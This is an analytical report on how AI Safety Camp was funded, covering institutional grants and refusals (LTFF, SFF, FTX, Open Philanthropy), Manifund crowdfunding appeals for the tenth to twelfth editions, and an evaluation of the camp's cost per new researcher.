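By July 2022, FTX had supplied nearly half of the camp's $600,000 and the SFF 22%, which leaves about 30% from the LTFF. The program needs money every year, but it relied on only three funders, and they were not fully independent of each other.

Some of the LTFF's money came from Tallinn, who also funded the SFF. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *July 2021* that the LTFF received $675,000 from him through the SFF in the first half of 2021. In its next round, the SFF recommended another $1,417,000 of his money for the LTFF, the largest award in that round. Open Philanthropy never funded the camp directly, but it probably helped pay for it through the LTFF, since it provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022.

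The same people could also be involved at both funders. Oliver Habryka was an LTFF manager and one of the six SFF recommenders in the second half of 2021. In their late-2023 appeal, the camp's organisers wrote that one evaluator had assessed them for both funders in the latest round. Applying to two funders helps an applicant less when one person's doubts can count against it at both.

The LTFF has since closed. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its managers said they had decided to step back, and that donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money. Some of them planned to keep making grants part-time elsewhere. The replacement, described in EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, usually makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. The cost of a basic edition of the camp would fall within that range, but the new fund is for individuals, new organisations and new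 projects at existing ones. The camp might win support for a new project, though salaries for a twelfth edition of an established program look harder to fund.

Of the three institutions that paid for the camp's early growth, only the SFF is still making grants.

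## Funders' statements: why they gave and why they declined

The fullest public explanations of why funders supported the camp or declined to come from Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the LTFF's grants to the camp from 2019 to 2021 and later gave his reasons for recommending against another. He was one manager, and his colleagues may have weighed things differently. But in EA Funds' May 2021 report he described the LTFF as the camp's "most central and reliable funder", so his opinion mattered a great deal.

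### The grants of 2019

Habryka first recommended funding the camp in March 2019, drawing on broadly positive reports from past participants. He wrote in EA Funds' April 2019 report that the camp seemed to encourage rigorous reasoning and clear explanation, and that people in Europe had too few chances to work on AI alignment. He wasn't sure he had seen any significant results from the first two camps, though he thought this might be because he had little contact with people in Europe. The cost was small compared with the good he expected, and he was fairly confident the grant was a good bet.

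He also worried that, with few openings in Europe, the camp could become the main place for alignment work there and do lasting damage if its quality was poor. He took the risk of conflict most seriously. Reviews of earlier camps suggested that conflict had affected many participants, and people on a long residential program can't easily avoid each other.

Nicole Ross, who worked on a separate grants program at the Centre for Effective Altruism and had considered funding the camp, had similar concerns. She worried that very talented people might leave with a low opinion of the field if they clashed with others or were far ahead of them. The organisers also had to be ready for serious misconduct, such as sexual harassment. Habryka wrote that he would want to engage with the organisers a fair bit more before recommending a renewal.

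The renewal came five months later. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), the organisers wanted to run a fourth camp for 25 to 30 people. They planned a workshop to choose projects and form teams, several weeks of online work, a retreat of six or seven days and some mentoring afterwards. They cited two conference papers, several pieces of software, about ten blog posts and several people who had entered the field sooner as evidence of past results. They admitted it was hard to know what would have happened without the camp.

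Habryka recommended $41,000 but recalled in EA Funds' 2021 report that he had been less certain about this grant than about any other he recommended that round. He had received little evidence about the last two camps and had low expectations for most work of this kind. His biggest concern was that newcomers got too little feedback and mentoring. Everyone at the second camp had produced something, such as a paper or code, which he counted in its favour, but he saw no sign that any alignment researcher had commented on this work.

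His general remarks on the August round help explain why he recommended a grant he had so many doubts about. He could choose only from the applications he received, so he often funded one of very few projects of a kind he thought important, provided it passed "a moderate bar for quality". He warned readers not to mistake his criticisms for a low opinion of the grants. The case for a program funded on this basis weakens when similar programs appear or the fund raises its standard.

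The $41,000 also explains most of a gap in the camp's grant records. It raises the LTFF's 2019 total from $54,000 to $95,000 and brings all awards before FTX's to $310,000. That leaves $290,000 of the EA Forum's $600,000 total for the FTX Future Fund, which fits the description "nearly half".

Habryka viewed the camp more favorably in November 2019, when the LTFF made its third grant to the camp, for the Toronto edition. He had contacted more past participants, whose answers were "quite positive" overall, and he had come to think that such programs were more important than he had assumed.

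### The review of 2021

Before recommending the larger 2021 grant, Habryka surveyed some past participants and talked to alumni who had gone on to do promising work. As far as he could tell, mentoring had not improved much. But some alumni told him they had benefited a great deal, and none reported any substantial harm. Everyone he reached thought the camp had been, at worst, slightly less useful than what they would otherwise have done.

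He had also come to think that newcomers' demand for such programs was higher than he had realised, and high enough to support several, so the camp was not crowding out similar ones. Because there were few others at the time, he did not expect a better camp to appear if this one closed.

Habryka still had doubts about mentoring, but he funded the camp because alumni reported benefits without harm and newcomers had few alternatives. His survey of alumni provided some evidence of how the camp had affected participants, but it was limited. He gave no numbers, and because he sought out alumni who had done promising work, he was likely to hear from people for whom the camp had gone well. Alumni who had left the field in frustration would have been harder to find.

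The lack of alternatives was no longer a reason to fund the camp by January 2024, when people arguing about it were comparing it with MATS (formerly SERI MATS), ARENA and Astra, which also prepare people for work in AI safety. Habryka did not cite these programs when he explained his refusal, but they would have weakened his 2021 case for funding the camp, whatever he thought of its projects.

### The refusal

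In January 2024, Thomas Kwa asked in the comments on Ellen and Linsefors's appeal whether anyone had written the case against the camp. Ellen replied by linking to a comment in which Habryka had explained his decision.

Habryka wrote that he assessed the camp for the LTFF mostly by looking at the research leads for the next edition and the teams they would have. He felt "unexcited about almost all the research directions and research leads". He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few, so he recommended against a grant. He still thought well of the LTFF's earlier grants to the camp.

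His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Under the research-lead format, a project depends mainly on its lead.
2. The leads for the next edition were markedly weaker than those of earlier years.
3. The results of earlier camps are therefore a poor guide to the next one.
4. Judged on their own merits, few of the planned projects were worth funding.
5. The LTFF should therefore not fund the camp.

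Habryka was not sure which edition he had assessed. He thought it was the 2023 virtual camp, which would be the eighth edition, but the LTFF awarded $72,500 for that edition's stipends in December 2022. Other managers may have disagreed with him, or the organisers may have asked for salaries as well and received money only for stipends. He may also have been thinking of the ninth edition, which the organisers prepared in 2023 and ran in 2024.

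In their late-2023 appeal, the organisers wrote that the person who had evaluated them for both the SFF and the LTFF in the last round was too busy. They said he had told them he guessed that he was not very interested in most of the projects they had found leads for, or in their area for restricting AI development. Ellen's reply to Habryka in 2024 implies that Habryka was this evaluator. If so, he may have studied the leads for one edition and given only a quick guess about the next. But this is the organisers' report of a private exchange, and they did not publish his full message.

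How much we can infer from the refusal depends on its date. If Habryka assessed the eighth edition, the first with research leads, he was comparing its leads with the mentors and self-organised teams of earlier camps, and the LTFF still paid for part of that edition. If he assessed the ninth, he had a more direct comparison, but the fund was short of money and had raised its standard.

Either way, a funder who likes only a few projects gets a much worse deal than the low average cost suggests. If the budget version of late 2023 paid for 29 projects and a funder saw value in only three, each of those three would cost about $19,000, not $2,000. In the normal version, with stipends, the figure would be about $104,000. Three is only an illustration, and Habryka may have seen a different budget. But he could have found the camp expensive without thinking that the other projects were harmful.

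In the same appeal, the organisers offered to earmark donations for whatever a donor wanted. But by early 2025, Ellen was resisting a suggestion that the camp raise money separately for technical research and advocacy. He feared the organisers would split into factions, each raising funds for its own projects. He also pointed out that all of them spent at least half their time on work for the whole program, so it made little sense to tie their pay to one area.

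### Whether the track record still counted

The organisers largely agree with Habryka about the importance of the leads. Linsefors wrote in January 2025 that once the organisers accept a project, it is pretty much in the lead's hands. The format gives every team someone with research experience, which partly addresses Habryka's earlier complaint about mentoring. But it also gives funders a list of people and plans to judge before anyone has done any work.

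A weak lead may matter less if the camp's main value is what participants learn, as Linsefors believes. Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021, wrote that in hindsight he had understood the problem poorly at the time, but that he found the camp somewhat useful for getting started in AI safety. A team can learn a lot from a research direction that fails, but it will probably learn less from a lead who reasons badly, so Habryka's doubts about the leads are more serious than his doubts about their topics.

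Habryka's claim that the leads had become weaker was his own judgement, and he gave no examples or scores. Lucius Bushnaq, the sixth-edition alumnus whose follow-up research the LTFF had funded, thought the projects for the ninth edition looked no worse on average than those in his own. This surprised him, because established mentors had proposed the earlier projects. He admitted that he had looked only briefly, and he had paid little attention to the 2023 camp, so he and Habryka may have been judging different projects.

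Linsefors did not claim that the leads were outstanding. She accepts any project that has a reasonable plan, a coherent account of how it might help and no large risk of doing harm. She discusses that account with each lead in her area. She has changed her mind many times about which approaches are promising, and she believes there is a significant chance that nobody has yet thought of the solution to alignment. She therefore wants people to follow their own ideas, without a central authority choosing among them.

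If Linsefors is right that nobody can reliably tell good research directions from bad ones, Habryka's lack of excitement is weak evidence against the camp's projects. That is a fair challenge to a funder who turns down a project for being unusual. But a funder with limited money still has to choose, and her argument gives no reason to prefer the camp's projects to anyone else's. It supports funding a wide range of ideas, though a donor would need another reason to do so through this camp, such as its low cost or the organisers' skill at improving plans.

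She also considered the worry that such loose selection would waste participants' time. She answered that participants are adults who can decide for themselves, because the organisers tell them what to expect and the leads give them enough detail to judge each project. That reasonably addresses the worry about participants, but a donor also has to ask what else the same money could do.

Bushnaq questioned whether weaker leads would make the camp much worse. As far as he knew, only his own edition, in 2022, had many established mentors. If the other camps had worked well without them, he reasoned, whatever made those camps succeed could still be there.

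Habryka's earlier reports support this argument. In both 2019 and 2021 he complained that the camp offered too little mentoring, but the alumni he heard from in 2021 had often benefited from it anyway. His evidence suggests that the camp could do good without much help from senior researchers.

But a team with a weak lead may be worse off than one with no mentor, since it depends on that lead for its topic and direction. Bushnaq's experience is also an imperfect test, because his edition was the one with mentors. Barnett's experience is more relevant, and his praise was milder. Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in the same edition as Bushnaq, found it hard to see how the camp could do more harm than good "unless something drastically changed since my cohort", and Habryka thought there had been such a change.

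Habryka wrote that his expectations had been substantially lower for camps after 2021. Taken literally, this includes the sixth edition, which Bushnaq and Hobbhahn both attended and which led to research that the LTFF funded. He may have meant the date loosely, but if not, his expectations look too low for at least that camp.

The LTFF sometimes funded people whose plans did not excite its managers. In the 2021 round, another manager recommended $3,273 for David Reber, who planned to work on a project at the camp, despite mixed feelings about the research. The manager argued that good researchers, such as Reber's collaborator Michael Cohen, deserved "a sort of tenure" to follow their own ideas. In the same round, Habryka recommended a grant to David Manheim because he trusted Manheim's judgement, although Manheim's specific project had not excited him.

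The camp could ask for similar trust, but its leads change every year, while a researcher remains the same person from one grant to the next. The organisers are common to all the editions, so a funder could ask how well the leads they chose in the past had turned out. By the end of 2023, though, the camp had completed only one edition in the new format, so there was little evidence. Assessing the next edition's leads was a sensible way to fill that gap, even if Habryka gave too little weight to what alumni had told him.

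### Habryka's objection in 2025

A year later, in a January 2025 discussion about funding the eleventh edition, Habryka gave a different reason, this time for his own decision not to support the camp. He wrote that he would consider filling the funding gap if he had not seen a change in Ellen, and called this "really the primary reason" for his decision. His best guess was that closing the camp would be slightly good, and he hoped someone else would start something similar.

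Habryka objected to how Ellen argued, not to the idea of stopping AI development, which he called reasonable and good. In his opinion, Ellen kept making arguments that were impossible to follow, made false statements with great confidence and reacted badly when people explained what was wrong. He added that people had already spent many hours giving Ellen feedback on his views. In the same discussion, a past participant did object to the idea of stopping AI development, and to Ellen's campaigning against AI-generated art.

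Habryka also believed this had affected the camp. He said many people close to the camp had told him it had become worse as a result. He also said it matters who can shape a community. He judged the most recent editions negatively, though he saw some good in them and was not very confident in his judgment.

Ellen asked Habryka to specify whether he objected to Ellen's public criticism of generative AI, the intensity of his messages, or his argument that nobody can adequately control artificial general intelligence (AGI). Ellen thought people on the forum had several times pushed aside someone with unpopular ideas without taking much care to engage with them.

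His argument about control begins with the claim that a more capable system needs more parts, and that the number of ways those parts can interact with each other and their surroundings grows even faster. Over time, he argues, something like evolution will favour some of the resulting effects, including ones deadly to humans, and no control system could detect and correct them all. Ellen said that Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk, was working with two mathematicians at the camp to formalise a simple model of this argument. Ellen added that he would be interested to see how Habryka responded once a core part of it was in mathematical form.

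Ellen had accepted some criticism of his writing a year earlier. In the discussion under Ellen and Linsefors's appeal, he wrote that he should have spent far more time checking and refining his early 2023 posts on the limits of control. He had since become more selective about what he posted and was talking to more researchers one to one.

Linsefors doubted that Ellen's views had lowered the quality of the projects. Each organiser could accept projects independently, and so far Ellen had not accepted any she would have rejected. Outside the Stop/Pause area, Ellen handled only logistics. She would be surprised if many people were avoiding the camp because of him. She asked Habryka in what way the camp had become worse.

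Habryka replied that he knew of at least three or four conversations in which people had serious hesitations about the camp because of Ellen. He said he would advise people against taking part for the same reason. He didn't give an example of a project that had suffered.

Applications to join teams rose sharply for the tenth edition, so people were not staying away in general. The camp could still have lost well-informed applicants with other options, the people Habryka is likely to know. But three or four conversations within one person's circle are a small sample. Bushnaq, who also knew many people around the camp, had not heard that it had become worse. Habryka's report gave him "serious pause", and he asked for details because they might change his decision to support the camp.

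Bushnaq's experience also suggests that a participant can reject Ellen's arguments and still benefit from the camp. During the sixth edition, he discussed the limits of control with Ellen, was not convinced, and eventually stopped because he found the discussion draining. He still liked and respected Ellen, and he thought the edition had been fantastic. He did not think Ellen's ideas had become any stranger since then, and he would rather support the camp again than hope that something better would replace it.

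In January 2024 Barnett was worried about three of the four projects in Ellen's area, which seemed to him to be about communication, politics or advocacy. He thought they could make people in AI safety look careless or uninformed if they went badly, and that newcomers might not realise how unusual the views behind them were. He would have preferred research on the same subjects, such as a report on how lawyers and programmers could stop AI companies from using their data.

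Ellen answered that he had set careful limits for each project. One was journalism about the misuse of generative AI, and another helped creative professionals use existing law. The project on messages to Congress would assess possible campaigns without carrying them out. He had hesitated over that one and approved it on condition that the lead recruit people experienced in policy communication, which the lead did. Barnett remained fairly worried about poor advocacy, but he thought the camp was probably good on balance.

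Better leads might have changed Habryka's recommendation to the LTFF, but probably would not have won his support in 2025. Ellen's involvement was the obstacle, and the camp couldn't easily remove him, since Linsefors thought he was the person who had kept it going. One of his fellow organisers acknowledged in early 2025 that Ellen's image was getting in the way of funding, but wrote that there would be no camp without him. The same organiser suggested that donors could give anonymously, as some already had. This would help donors who worried about being associated with Ellen, but not those who, like Habryka, worried about his influence on the community.

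Other people who direct grants took a different view. According to an update to Ellen and Linsefors's appeal, Zvi Mowshowitz had put the camp at the top of his recommendations for organisations that bring new talent into the field. He was later one of the three recommenders in the SFF group that gave the camp its 2025 award, so his support may have helped it get that money.

### Open Philanthropy

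Much less information is available about Open Philanthropy's reasons, and Ellen's explanations are mostly guesses. He wrote that the funder's programs supported university courses, individuals making early career decisions and programs that select "highly talented" young people. The camp has no university backing and does not try to select the most promising applicants.

He also suspected that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had not helped. He stood by the criticism, but admitted that he had been blunt and wanted to be more careful in future. He had also heard secondhand that another organisation, which he did not name, had to adopt research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked in order to get money. He and Linsefors were not prepared to do that.

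After the ninth edition, Ellen wrote that Linsefors was preparing an application to an Open Philanthropy open call for projects that help more people work on global catastrophic risks. It is unclear whether Linsefors sent it.

Open Philanthropy commented publicly in early 2025, after a former participant suggested that Ellen's public positions made it politically impossible for the funder to support the camp. The head of Open Philanthropy's team for building capacity on global catastrophic risks, who had evaluated the camp in the past, replied that the leaders' involvement in protests against AI had played no part in the decision to turn it down. The team head added that, for a training program of this kind, the team was unlikely to consider involvement in protests alone a significant factor.

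This is better evidence than Ellen's guesses because it comes from someone who took part in the assessment, but it rules out only one explanation. The reply did not give the real reason for the refusal or say whether the refused request was the one to replace the FTX money in early 2023 or a later application. It also leaves open whether Ellen's criticism of the funder, or his way of arguing, had counted against the camp.

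### Who asked for the money

The camp also had difficulty with funders partly because Linsefors does not write grant applications. In January 2025, she attributed this to several bad experiences. The last was in 2021, when she and a colleague applied to the LTFF for money for AI Safety Support, another organisation she had helped to start. The fund agreed to pay her colleague's salary but not hers. By her account, the managers had decided they did not like her personally.

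She accepted that the decision was theirs, but it upset her so much that she left effective altruism and AI safety for a year. She did not blame anyone for how it affected her. She found crowdfunding very stressful, but easier than applying for grants. She was grateful to Ellen for taking on the fundraising, and for hiring her when she believed she was the one grant-makers wanted to avoid.

Ellen did all the fundraising while the two of them ran the camp alone, and still did most of it in early 2025 because Kralisch was new. In late 2023 the organisers admitted that they spent little time getting to know funders or explaining their views to them, and thought this had contributed to the shortage of money. Someone other than Ellen might have found it easier to make the camp's case to Habryka, but Linsefors was not willing to apply for grants and the camp could not afford to hire a fundraiser.

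## Crowdfunding appeals: what was asked for and what was raised

Between December 2023 and early 2026, the organisers launched three public appeals on Manifund, for the tenth, eleventh and twelfth editions. By late November 2026 the appeals had raised $153,938 from 65 gifts. That is less than the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended for the camp in 2025 alone, and less than the tenth edition cost. But the first two appeals brought in money when the organisers had little or none for the next edition and said they would otherwise have to move on.

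### How a Manifund request works

Anyone can post a project on Manifund by describing the work and setting a funding goal, a minimum and a deadline for pledges. If donors pledge at least the minimum by the deadline and Manifund's staff approve the project, Manifund pays out the money. If donors pledge less than the minimum, they all get their money back. A funded project can keep collecting donations towards its goal. *Announcing Manifund Regrants* compares the site to Kickstarter.

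The funding minimum protects donors from paying for a project that never raises enough to start. A donor named Jason relied on this when he offered $500 for the eleventh edition. He didn't understand why others weren't keener to give, but his offer would take effect only if they gave about thirty times as much, and he would be less worried about their reluctance if they did.

Some of the money on the site passes through regrantors, whom donors trust to choose projects for them. Manifund's *Ways to give* says the site takes 5% of donations. The camp's first payout equalled the total of its first 17 gifts to the dollar, so the site must have taken any cut before the money reached the project.

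### The tenth edition

In *Funding Case AI Safety Camp*, posted in December 2023, the organisers wrote that donations would decide whether they ran a tenth edition or put the camp on hold indefinitely. Their example budgets started at $58,000, but they set the Manifund minimum at $28,000.

A month later, five donors had pledged $7,000. On 24 January 2024, Ellen and Linsefors warned that this might be the last camp and asked for the remaining $21,000. Without it, Manifund would return the $7,000 to the donors. A donor who gave the full $21,000 would therefore have secured $28,000 for the camp, while a $1,000 gift would have reached the camp only if others gave the other $20,000.

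The camp had also received €5,000 privately, which did not count towards the minimum. Lucius Bushnaq, the sixth-edition alumnus, said in the comments that he was the donor. He wrote that when he heard the camp was not getting funding, his reaction "was that this seemed insane".

Ellen and Linsefors reported that most people were surprised to learn the camp had no money, and they believed donations would come if more people knew. The response partly supported this. About 85% of the first payout of $48,257 came from pledges made after the warning, and two gifts of $15,000 made up most of that. Alexander Mont gave twice, the second time to help "get it over the line". Even so, the organisers asked Manifund for two more weeks to keep the appeal from failing.

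Austin Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, praised the organisers for attracting many donors from effective altruism instead of a large donation from an established funder. There were many donors, but the two largest gifts made up 62% of the first payout.

A second payout brought the total to $57,367, which was $633 short of the budget version, and Bushnaq's private gift more than covered the difference. After the ninth edition ended, Ellen agreed with a commenter that the camp had only just raised enough for a budget version. He added that even this was an overstatement, because he and Linsefors had earned nothing from that edition.

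In the end they ran a much better-funded tenth edition. In his final report on Manifund, Ellen put its cost at $189,000:

- $110,000 for three organisers' salaries
- $76,000 for stipends
- $2,000 to reimburse teams
- $1,000 for software

That is about $1,000 for each of the 187 participants. The Manifund appeal eventually raised $68,463, a little over a third of the total.

When Ellen launched the next appeal, he listed $103,000 raised over the previous twelve months: $65,500 on Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in SFF speculation grants. Other money must have covered the remaining $86,000 of the edition's cost and the backpay for the ninth. If his list is complete, the money he said the organisers had found in mid-2024 did not come from new donors. The camp probably already held it, most likely as part of the $255,000 it had frozen after FTX collapsed.

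If so, the camp had more to fall back on in January 2024 than its appeal for $28,000 suggested. The organisers mentioned the frozen money in their funding case, and they could not have known then when it would be safe to spend. Ellen wrote that the donations had got them "out of a pickle" and let them start preparing the tenth edition. The appeal probably helped most by keeping the two organisers from taking other work until more money became available.

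### The eleventh edition

The camp needed another appeal at the end of 2024 because the SFF had given it speculation grants that year but no main grant. Ellen reported feedback from one person who called themselves "a big believer in this project". The SFF's general explanation was that about 100 projects had applied and that money had become tighter after Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community, a movement closely linked to effective altruism.

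*Funding Case* (Ellen, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024) announced the new appeal on 23 December, with tiers from $15,000 to $300,000. The $15,000 minimum was about half the previous one. The lower minimum reduced the risk of losing everything donors had pledged, but it also meant the appeal could succeed on Manifund without raising enough for a full edition.

By 21 January 2025, with eleven days left, donors had pledged $6,000. Ellen (2025) warned in *We don't want to post again* that without funding the organisers would probably take on other commitments, and that the team would then be much harder to bring back together.

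Two large gifts, of $20,000 and $12,020, took the appeal past its minimum, and either would have been enough. Both must have come after the warning, since each is larger than everything pledged by that date. With 17 smaller gifts worth $7,980, they brought the total to exactly $40,000, the price of an edition with 25 projects. The donor of the $12,020 probably chose that amount to reach the 25-project tier.

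While the appeal was running, Chen thought it had less support than the previous one. Ellen checked the dates of his email notifications and replied that donations were arriving faster this time. But the appeal eventually raised $45,185, a third less than the previous one and well below the $70,000 needed for a third organiser. The camp still listed 27 projects, two more than the tier promised, though by then the SFF had recommended its 2025 award.

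### The twelfth edition and the matching pledge

The third appeal, Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, had a goal of $90,000, a minimum of $20,000 and a deadline of 6 March 2026. It contained no warning that the camp might close. Its main attraction was the matching pledge in the SFF's award, which still had $90,000 available.

To have a gift matched dollar for dollar, donors had to make it by 31 March, email the organisers a receipt and agree to let the SFF contact them.

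The camp set its goal at $90,000 because the SFF would match donations, bringing the total to the $180,000 it wanted for the edition and some runway. Basic operation required $126,000, of which $63,000 had to come from donors.

On 24 January the appeal had no pledges. Within weeks, one donor gave $40,000, twice the minimum. By November, four more gifts had added $290. If the SFF matched every gift, the appeal brought in $80,580. That is less than two-thirds of the cost of basic operation, but more than the $61,000 that the two-organiser plan for the eleventh edition would have cost.

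Copies of the appeal differ on how much of the match remained. The Manifund copy still listed $90,000 in June 2026, while another copy lists $50,000. The second copy is probably later, because it counts eleven past editions instead of ten. The $40,000 difference equals the large gift, which the SFF had probably agreed to match by the time the second copy was written. If so, the camp lost the chance to claim about $50,000 when the match expired, unless donors gave elsewhere.

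Almost no small donors took the chance to have their donations to the camp doubled. Perhaps they thought the camp no longer needed their money after the SFF's award. The appeal, for the twelfth edition, also attracted less attention than earlier ones. On the EA Forum, where readers vote posts up or down, it had a score of 10, compared with 87 for the January 2024 warning and about 40 for the January 2025 warning.

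By late November, Ellen had withdrawn all but $13,021 of what the three appeals had raised, including most of the money for the twelfth edition. The withdrawals don't show how he spent the money.

### Fewer donors and larger gifts

The totals below come from the transactions on Ellen's Manifund profile, *Remmelt Ellen*. A person who gave twice counts as two gifts.

| Edition | Minimum | Raised | Gifts | Median gift | Largest gift | Total from gifts under $10,000 |
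|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $28,000 | $68,463 | 35 | $250 | $15,000 (two) | $38,463 |
| 11 | $15,000 | $45,185 | 25 | $100 | $20,000 | $13,165 |
| 12 | $20,000 | $40,290 | 5 | $90 | $40,000 | $290 |

The total raised fell by about two-fifths from the first appeal to the third, while the amount from gifts under $10,000 fell almost to zero. Without those smaller gifts, the first appeal would still have raised $30,000, just above its minimum but far short of the cost of the budget version. Almost all the money in the third appeal came from one person.

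All three appeals met their minimums, but this is weak evidence of how much good the camp does, because the organisers chose the minimums themselves and could set them low. Meeting a minimum shows that a few people wanted the camp to continue and were willing to pay part of the cost. In the second and third appeals, a single donor could have decided the result.

### Who gave, and why

Twelve donors to the eleventh edition explained in the comments why they gave. Eight of them had taken part in the camp, and together they gave $6,250. Bushnaq gave $5,500 of that, apparently $500 during the original appeal and $5,000 later. He wrote that without the camp he would probably have started working in AI safety at least a year later, if at all. He added that the usual donors had been wrong about the camp "over and over and over again".

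The other alumni gave between $50 and $200 each. Kai Williams wrote that the camp gave him a way into AI safety that he didn't think he would have had otherwise. Ariel Gil of AI Standards Lab guessed that without the camp he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later. Kanad Chakrabarti valued how welcoming the camp was and thought it prepared people for more intensive programs.

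Donors from outside the camp relied more on what other people said about it:

- Isaak Freeman, an early donor to the tenth edition, gave what he called a seed grant "without any in-depth evaluation".
- Jay Bailey gave $1,000 to the eleventh because many people seemed to have entered the field through the camp and it cost much less than MATS. He thought it was the cheapest way he knew to produce AI safety talent, but admitted that his view was "largely based on vibes".
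- Chen also gave $1,000 to the eleventh. He knew few past participants and was mostly going by what he had read online, but he believed in rewarding people who had already done good work.

These are reasonable grounds for a small gift, but they add little independent evidence about the camp, because the donors may all have heard the same stories from the same satisfied alumni.

The twelve donors who commented gave a total of $8,760, less than a fifth of what the appeal raised. The two largest donors, who together gave 71%, did not explain their gifts in the public comments. They may have been alumni or have studied the camp closely. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the comments about why people gave $100, but very little about why anyone gave $20,000.

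Chen is also a Manifund regrantor, but he did not say whether his $1,000 was his own money or came from a budget he managed for others. During the appeal for the tenth edition, Ellen referred readers to notes in a chat channel for grant-makers by Marcus Abramovitch, another regrantor. The transaction list has no names, so other regrantors may have given too.

Commenting on the January 2024 warning, William Kiely asked whether alumni could fill the funding gap, which he said he would take as a strong sign that the camp was worth funding. Linsefors answered that the organisers had approached alumni and received some donations. Split among the 251 participants of the first eight editions, the missing $21,000 would have come to about $84 each. Many alumni were students or had just started work, so even gifts that covered only part of the gap would count as evidence. But a person who found the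 camp useful may prefer to give elsewhere, and the donor comments come only from people who chose to give to the camp.

### Mowshowitz's recommendation

The organisers' most prominent endorsement came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. They quoted his 2024 recommendation at the top of their appeal for the eleventh edition.

He wrote that "by all accounts they are the gold standard for this type of thing" and thought the camp could achieve a lot for its cost. The twelfth edition's appeal quotes the same words but dates them November 2025, so he seems to have repeated his recommendation.

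He praised the camp strongly, partly because he liked the format and partly because everyone said the organisers were great. He wrote that the camp was where he would start "if" he were going to back a program of this kind, which is a weaker endorsement than telling donors to prioritise such programs.

Mowshowitz's recommendation also overlaps with the SFF's support, since he and Nell Watson both belonged to the group behind the 2025 award. A donor who saw the SFF's match as independent confirmation of his opinion might have counted it twice. Watson had given $200 to the eleventh edition and written that the camp had supported her projects over several cohorts.

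### Repeated warnings

The warnings of January 2024 and January 2025 were each followed by about 85% of the money in the first batch. They probably helped, but the figures don't show how much, because people often wait to pledge until a deadline is close. Both appeals also depended on two large donors, and a warning can succeed by reaching just one such donor.

The organisers had good reason to worry, but the camp survived both times and found larger sums within the year, first in mid-2024 and then through the SFF award of 2025. Someone who gave in response to the first warning could reasonably have doubted the second, even if it was just as sincere.

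In early 2025, one commenter wrote that the organisers could only warn so many times that a camp might be the last, and that donors would want to know that saving it once would leave it more secure. The commenter also suspected that the $300,000 goal discouraged small gifts, because people could easily miss that the minimum was only $15,000.

One of the organisers answered that the camp had survived every year, and that running the program they thought best had a good record of attracting money. That was a fair reason not to redesign the camp for funders who might never pay, but it also gave donors a reason to think the camp would survive without them. The title Ellen chose that January, *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"*, suggests that he knew the warning could not work indefinitely.

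## Evaluations: whether the low cost bought good value

In their January 2024 appeal, Ellen and Linsefors told donors that the camp created one new AI safety researcher for roughly every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. They took the figure from Holton and Yagudin, who assessed the camp for Arb Research. This estimate matters more to a donor than the budgets do, because a low cost per participant can still be poor value if few participants go on to do anything useful.

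### How Arb Research reached the figure

Arb surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 replies, about 10% of the total. It also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions, whether or not they had answered the survey, although the organisers' statistics show only 91 participants in those editions.

A person counted as a new researcher if they had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, excluding the camp project and any follow-up to it. Of the 101 people, 21 qualified. Holton and Yagudin then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly turned towards AI safety after the camp.

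Participants' own opinions served only as a check on this figure. Four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate would be four in 249, or 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin trusted the career data most and put a 70% probability on a rate between 5% and 10%.

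They then divided the organisers' proposed yearly budget by the number of new researchers they expected from 100 participants:

| Budget | Conversion rate | New researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 10% | 10 | $6,000 |
| $60,000 | 5% | 5 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | 10% | 10 | $30,000 |
| $300,000 | 5% | 5 | $60,000 |

The advertised range of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher comes from the two middle rows, which describe different camps. The $12,000 figure assumes a cheap camp with a low success rate, and the $30,000 figure assumes a camp with full stipends and a high success rate. At a success rate of 7.9% for both, a new researcher would cost about $7,600 in the cheap camp and $38,000 in the camp with stipends. The appeal therefore overstated the cost per researcher for the cheap camp and understated it for the camp with stipends.

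### Unpaid work

The proposed budgets include the organisers' salaries, so the estimate counts their work as a cost, but only for the months they planned to pay themselves.

The ninth edition's costs allow a rough check of the advertised range. It cost about $101,000 in cash, or between $157,000 and $227,000 with the organisers' unpaid time included. If 7.9% of its 122 team members became researchers, each would cost about $10,500 in cash, or $16,000 to $24,000 with unpaid time included. Counting the unpaid time raises the cost per researcher substantially, but it stays within the advertised range.

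The project leads' work is harder to price. The minimum hours of forty leads would be worth about $245,000 at the organisers' rate, and full stipends would cover $60,000 of that. Adding the remaining $185,000 or so would raise the cost of the camp's $313,000 plan by about 60%. But counting all of it would overstate the cost, since leads get help with projects they wanted to do anyway.

### Who would have entered the field anyway

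Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety. Excluding participants with research experience only partly solves this problem, because a student who had never done research could still have been determined to work in the field and might have found another way in.

Suppose a camp has 100 participants and eight become researchers. The table shows how the cost changes if only some of the eight needed the camp and everything else stays the same.

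| Researchers who needed the camp | Cost of each, $60,000 camp | Cost of each, $300,000 camp |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $7,500 | $37,500 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $150,000 |

For comparison, Holton and Yagudin found that the LTFF's grants for people building their research skills averaged $53,000 for a full year. Even if every such grant created a new researcher, the cheap camp would cost less in all three rows. The camp with stipends would lose its advantage if at least half of its new researchers would have entered the field anyway. The case for the basic program is therefore much more robust than the case for paying everyone to attend.

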